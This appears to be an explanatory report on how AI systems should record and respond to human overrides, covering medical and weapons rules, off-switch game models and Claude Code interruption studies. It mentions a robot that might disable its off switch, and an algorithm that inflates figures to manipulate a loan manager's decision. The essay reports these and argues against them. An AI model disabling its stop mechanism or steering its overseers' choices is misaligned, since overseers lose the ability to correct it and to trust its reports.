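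A 2016 US law exempts some clinical decision software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for its advice themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains these conditions in guidance that it finalized in 2022 and revised in January 2026. The 2022 version recommends that the software alert clinicians to missing or unexpected input values, which could help a doctor notice that the system lacks something she knows. The guidance, which is not binding, concerns what a clinician can see before deciding and doesn't call for logging overrides, reasons or inputs.

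#### US weapons

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also applies the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for auditable data sources and documentation. Those principles concern how a system is built and tested, and the directive does not specifically require anyone to record each override, its reason or the inputs behind it. Software that only suggests targets to people, as Maven does, may not count as a weapon system at all.

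| Rule | Override recorded? | Reason recorded? | Inputs recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Not expressly | No | Only for biometric matches |
| HTI-1, before HTI-5 takes effect | Software must be able to export it for evidence-based advice | Only if the user gives one | No |
| FDA guidance on clinical decision software | No | No | No |
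| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Not specifically | No | Not for each decision |

Organisations that have to prove their oversight works may need more than these rules spell out. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies that an organisational chart won't be enough evidence under the AI Act. It recommends naming the reviewer, defining what the reviewer may decide and what should trigger an intervention, and recording what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A hospital or university that buys its software can also require the snapshot in the contract, with a right to copies until the outcomes are known.

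## What a system should do when it is overridden

Stored records mostly help later patients, but a doctor's reason for an override can also help the current patient if the doctor gives it while the order is still open. The software then has four main options.

| Response | What it adds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Comply silently | Nothing, but the decision takes effect at once | Nobody learns the reason, and a mistaken override goes through |
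| Comply and ask for the fact | A reason for the log | Takes time and doesn't improve today's decision |
| Recompute with the fact and show the new result | A test of whether the fact explains the disagreement | May pressure the person to give in |
| Ask a second person | Another opinion before anyone acts | Causes delay, and adds little if both people read the same record |

The best response to an override depends on how much time there is and how much harm a mistake could do. A pilot has no time to answer questions during a collision warning, so the system has to ask them after the flight. Before something irreversible, such as an air strike or a possibly lethal dose, it makes sense to have a second person review the decision. That person should look at the evidence before hearing what the first person decided.

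### The recompute loop

Suppose hospital software recommends 100 mg a day of a drug that the kidneys clear from the body. Its inputs include a kidney function score of 75 (lower scores mean worse function) from a test four months ago. The doctor orders 50 mg instead.

1. The software accepts her order and shows her the inputs it used, with their dates.
2. It asks which input is wrong or missing. She can also answer "None, I disagree".
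3. She enters a score of 38, from a test at another hospital this morning.
4. The software replaces the 75 with 38, changes nothing else and calculates the dose again. It leaves out the dose she ordered, because a model could otherwise move toward her answer without using the test result.
5. It shows the old and new results side by side. Her order stands unless she changes it.

The new result helps to explain the disagreement:

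- If it is 50 mg, the old test score explains the whole gap, and the hospital needs to get newer results into the software.
- If it is 75 mg, the old score explains half of the gap. The rest is a difference in judgment.
- If it is still 100 mg, a newer score won't end the disagreement. Developers should check how the software uses kidney function.
- If it is 25 mg, the doctor was right to reduce the dose but may not have reduced it enough. She can still correct the order, whereas a reviewer who noticed this a month later would be too late.

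If she answers "None, I disagree", she has made a judgment override and the system has nothing to recompute. If the list already includes the score of 38, seeing it there can also keep her from counting her patient's poor kidney function twice.

The loop still can't show what the doctor would have done without the new score. The software should store every value she enters, because a hurried doctor could keep changing the score until the two doses match. Penda Health's AI Consult already had part of this loop, since it rechecked the record when a clinician added to her notes.

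### Why a system should let itself be stopped

In the loop, the doctor's order stands even if the new result contradicts it. A simple model shows why a system that aims to help her should accept this. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act at once, propose the action and wait for a human to allow or stop it, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure of U.

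The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

E means the average over the robot's beliefs about U, and π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead.

Suppose the action has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). If the robot waits for a human who always decides correctly, the human stops the action when it would be harmful, and the average rises to 8, a gain of 4.

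If the human makes the wrong choice in a share e of cases, the gain from waiting falls to 4 − 12e. It is 2.8 when she errs 10 percent of the time and zero when she errs a third of the time. When the robot is more confident, fewer mistakes are enough to erase the gain. If the chance of harm is only 2 percent, waiting gains 0.4 if the human never errs and nothing if she errs in about 4 percent of cases.

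Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume more realistically that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. When the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and a correction is any decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The second term is the robot's expected loss if corrections were random. Waiting is worthwhile only if the human's ability to tell good actions from bad ones outweighs that loss. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

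The robot in the model is unsure what the human wants, which is closest to a judgment override. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a robot that knew the human's wishes perfectly could choose a disastrous action if it lacked a key fact that she had. The same arithmetic applies to both cases, because the 20 percent chance of harm could come from an unknown preference or an unknown fact.

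In the model, the human is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might do better to disable the switch, investigate and then decide. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain would keep deferring to the human and be too inefficient to be useful.

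### When the system has information the human lacks

The person who overrides a system can also be missing a fact. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) analyzes a game in which the human knows how much she values each outcome and the AI knows how good its proposed action is.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. If the shelf is sound, this is worth +430 to the operator on average. If a bracket is about to give way, it is worth −840, because the stack will probably fall into the aisle. The robot's sensors can detect a bad bracket, but the operator can't see one from the floor. She knows only that 30 percent of such proposals are hazardous, so she values this one at:

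0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49

She therefore lets the robot proceed. She would stop it only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 430 / 1,270, or about 34 percent.

Now suppose the sensors detect a bad bracket. The robot can ask the operator to check the proposal, which costs 100 in lost time. If she treats the request as routine, her estimate stays at 30 percent and she still says yes. Asking would only waste time, so the robot goes ahead, and the stack probably falls.

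The result changes if both the robot and the operator understand that the robot asks only when it detects a hazard. A request then raises the operator's estimate of the chance of a hazard from 30 to 100 percent, and she stops the robot. Stopping loses 100 but avoids an expected loss of 840. The robot is not sure that she objects to falling stacks this much, but asking is worthwhile if the chance that she does is above 100 / 840, or about 12 percent.

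Unnecessary warnings would weaken this effect. Suppose only 1 percent of proposals are hazardous, and the robot warns about all of those and some of the safe ones. With the same payoffs, if it warns about more than roughly 2 percent of the safe proposals, fewer than 34 percent of its warnings are correct, and the operator would be right to ignore them all. She might eventually learn to be more careful from the fallen stacks that the warnings were supposed to prevent.

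After an override, a system should alert the person mainly when it has a specific fact they may lack. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew would have had a reason to climb if they had heard that TCAS had told the other aircraft to descend.

In Tong's model, the operator can stop the robot only after the robot asks. The model supports making warnings informative, but it doesn't support letting a system decide when people may stop it.

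### Telling people what a model lacks

People also need to know which facts the system doesn't have. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, tested whether reminding people of these missing facts helps. The 664 participants predicted house prices with a model's help. They saw eight features of each house, three of which the model lacked: the rating of the materials, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating.

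One group got no reminder of which features the model lacked, a second got one at the start, and a third got one at the start and another with every house. All participants practiced on 12 houses, learning the true price after each, and then predicted the prices of 12 more without feedback.

With constant reminders, participants who had more experience browsing homes relied more on a combination of the model's estimate and the features the model lacked. Without constant reminders, some had ignored the model altogether, and one gave its missing information as a reason. But neither kind of reminder significantly improved accuracy, and the single reminder at the start made less experienced participants' predictions worse.

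Participants in all three groups had learned during practice to use the ratings and the bathrooms, and their predictions were on average about $17,800 closer to the true price than the model's, so they may have learned little from the reminders. Reminders might help more on a crowded hospital screen, where a doctor could easily overlook a missing input, but the experiment didn't test that.

A general reminder also doesn't show how much a missing fact matters. Adding the type of heating to the model improved its accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the other features already reflected most of the same information. The recompute loop can show a doctor that a missing fact barely changes the result.

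### When to withhold a recommendation

A recommendation can influence people beyond the information it gives them. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who expects extra blame if she releases someone against an algorithm's advice and that person then offends. Let c₁ be the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved well, c₂ the cost of releasing someone who offends, and B the extra blame. When the algorithm recommends detention, the judge detains anyone whose risk is above:

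c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + B)

With c₁ = 1, c₂ = 3 and no extra blame, she detains people whose risk is above 25 percent. If the extra blame, B, is 2, the threshold falls to 17 percent. So if something she hears in court leads her to put a defendant's risk at 20 percent, she detains him, though she would have released him without the extra blame. McLaughlin and Spiess show that such pressure can make giving a recommendation worse than giving none. They suggest withholding it when the algorithm is least certain.

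A doctor could feel the same pressure if the software repeats its advice after she enters the fact behind her override. The software therefore needs to recalculate only once, and hospitals should not treat a repeated recommendation as proof that she was wrong.

In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested different kinds of recommendation in an online hiring game with 1,083 participants. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. All engineering applicants were good, as were 60 percent of sales applicants and 40 percent of communications applicants. Someone who made the best use of either the job or the personality type alone would be right 76 percent of the time.

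| Recommendations participants received | Correct decisions | Decisions against the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 percent | Not applicable |
| Best prediction for all applicants | 76.2 percent | 19.7 percent |
| The same, but withheld for two of the five personality types | 78.8 percent | 23.5 percent |
| Best prediction for sales and communications applicants, never withheld | 81.6 percent | 25.6 percent |
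| Designed for sales and communications applicants, and sometimes withheld | 80.1 percent | 28.2 percent |

Withholding some recommendations worked better than always giving the algorithm's best prediction. But the most successful algorithm always gave a recommendation. Its designers assumed that people would recognize good engineers without help, and chose the advice that was best for the other applicants. The difference between the top two groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that withholding is harmful.

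Participants who got the plain predictions overrode the least and did the worst of the four groups that received recommendations. A hospital that tries only to reduce its override rate could therefore make worse decisions. The game was easier than most real work, though, because participants could see exactly how job and personality type determined who was good.

### AI agents that people interrupt

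AI agents carry out long tasks in many steps, so people override them by refusing permission for a step or by interrupting. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how it wants its Claude models to behave, lists the models' limited knowledge of their context among the main causes of unsafe behavior. According to Anthropic's summary, the models should be "broadly safe", which includes "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI". A model can meet that requirement and still tell the user that it thinks stopping is a mistake.

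Anthropic also studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. The Decoder reports that 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17 percent happened because the agent was slow or did too much, and 5 percent because the user's requirements had changed. The largest category combines the two kinds of override, since missing context is outside information, but a correction could be either a new fact or a different view of the same code.

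An agent can often find out why it was overridden by asking. Suppose a coding agent is about to delete a database table that no code in the project uses, and the user stops it. If she says the finance team reads the table every month, the agent should add that fact to the project's notes and revise its plan. If she says she prefers to keep old tables, that preference may apply to her other projects too. The agent should not conclude in either case that deleting unused tables is always wrong.

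Experienced Claude Code users give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarizes the study, newer users approve every action automatically in 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40 percent. The site also reports that the interruption rate rises from 5 percent among newer users to about 9 percent among experienced ones. Experienced users seem to have stopped checking each action and instead intervene when something looks wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that, on complex tasks, the agent pauses to ask questions more often than users interrupt it.

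Asking too often causes problems, as it did in the warehouse. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93 percent of these requests. Over time, they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's alternative reduces the number of requests by using classifiers, which are models that sort actions by risk.

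Agents can also influence the people who are supposed to correct them. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favor, and the analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time. The analysts weren't necessarily wrong, since such analyses often have more than one reasonable answer. But the result is a reason for an agent to keep its reply to an override short, because arguing at length might talk the user out of a good decision.

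### Whether every override deserves equal deference

A system should arguably defer more to people who report a new fact than to people who only disagree. In the off-switch example, suppose people err 5 percent of the time when they rely on outside information and 40 percent of the time when they only weigh the shared facts differently. Deferring gains 3.4 in the first case and loses 0.8 in the second. If the two cases are equally common, deferring to everyone gains 1.3 on average, while deferring only to people with outside information gains 1.7.

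That extra 0.4 disappears if people who merely disagree learn to say they have a new fact. Override forms carry the same risk. The rule would also penalize a doctor who has noticed something real but can't put it into words.

A more serious problem is that the calculation relies on the system's own estimate of harm, which is often what the person disputes in a judgment override. Suppose the system estimates a 20 percent chance of harm, but the true chance is 40 percent. Acting at once is then worth −2 on average, while deferring to someone who errs 40 percent of the time is worth +0.4. The system would do better to defer even to this unreliable person, but it would calculate from its own estimate that it should not.

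A request to stop should therefore take effect immediately, whatever the reason for it. If people often override badly, their organisation should limit their authority in advance instead of letting the software judge each stop as it happens.

The off-switch game assumes that stopping is harmless, which isn't always true. A car that stops on a railway crossing or an agent that halts halfway through moving customer records can cause harm. Designers need to choose a safe stopping point, such as the roadside or the last complete copy of the records, and the system should go to that point without trying to finish its task.

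An override can also start a dangerous action, such as a drug order placed despite a warning of a fatal reaction. If there is time, the hospital can require a second person to approve the order. This requirement should depend on how much harm the order could do, so that nobody can avoid it by claiming to have new information.

### What a system should learn from being stopped

A system can obey a stop without changing how it acts in future. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, the robot treats the stop as evidence that its proposed action was bad. They contrast this with work by Orseau and Armstrong, who asked how to keep interruptions from distorting what a system learns. Orseau and Armstrong showed that, with limits on how often people interrupt, some learning methods can still learn the behavior that would be best without interruptions.

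Both approaches can be right, because one concerns the present action and the other concerns future ones. Suppose workers stop a warehouse robot every afternoon because a delivery truck is about to cross its path, and the robot can't see the delivery schedule. The robot should treat each stop as good evidence that moving at that moment is dangerous. But it needs the schedule as an input, because if it learns that the path itself is bad, it will take a longer route all day.

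If the workers have the same information as the robot and stop it because they think it drives too fast, the stop may be a reason to change how it drives in general. Developers should first compare its speed with its record of collisions and near misses. Until they know why people stopped the robot, they can store the event without training on it, since a model trained on override logs alone often learns the wrong behavior.

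Developers should also avoid rewarding a system simply for being overridden less. Xu and Dean (2023) show in *Decision-aid or Controller?* how an algorithm could learn a person's habits and adjust its advice to control the final decision. In their example, a loan manager is too cautious and treats an 80 percent chance of repayment as if it were 67 percent. So the algorithm shows him 94 percent, and he acts as if the chance were 80 percent.

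Xu and Dean assume that the manager has no private information. If he were cautious because he had heard that the applicant's employer was closing, the inflated figure would offset caution that was based on a fact the algorithm lacked. The method also works less well once the manager realizes what is happening and responds strategically, because the algorithm can then convey only a range that contains the best decision.
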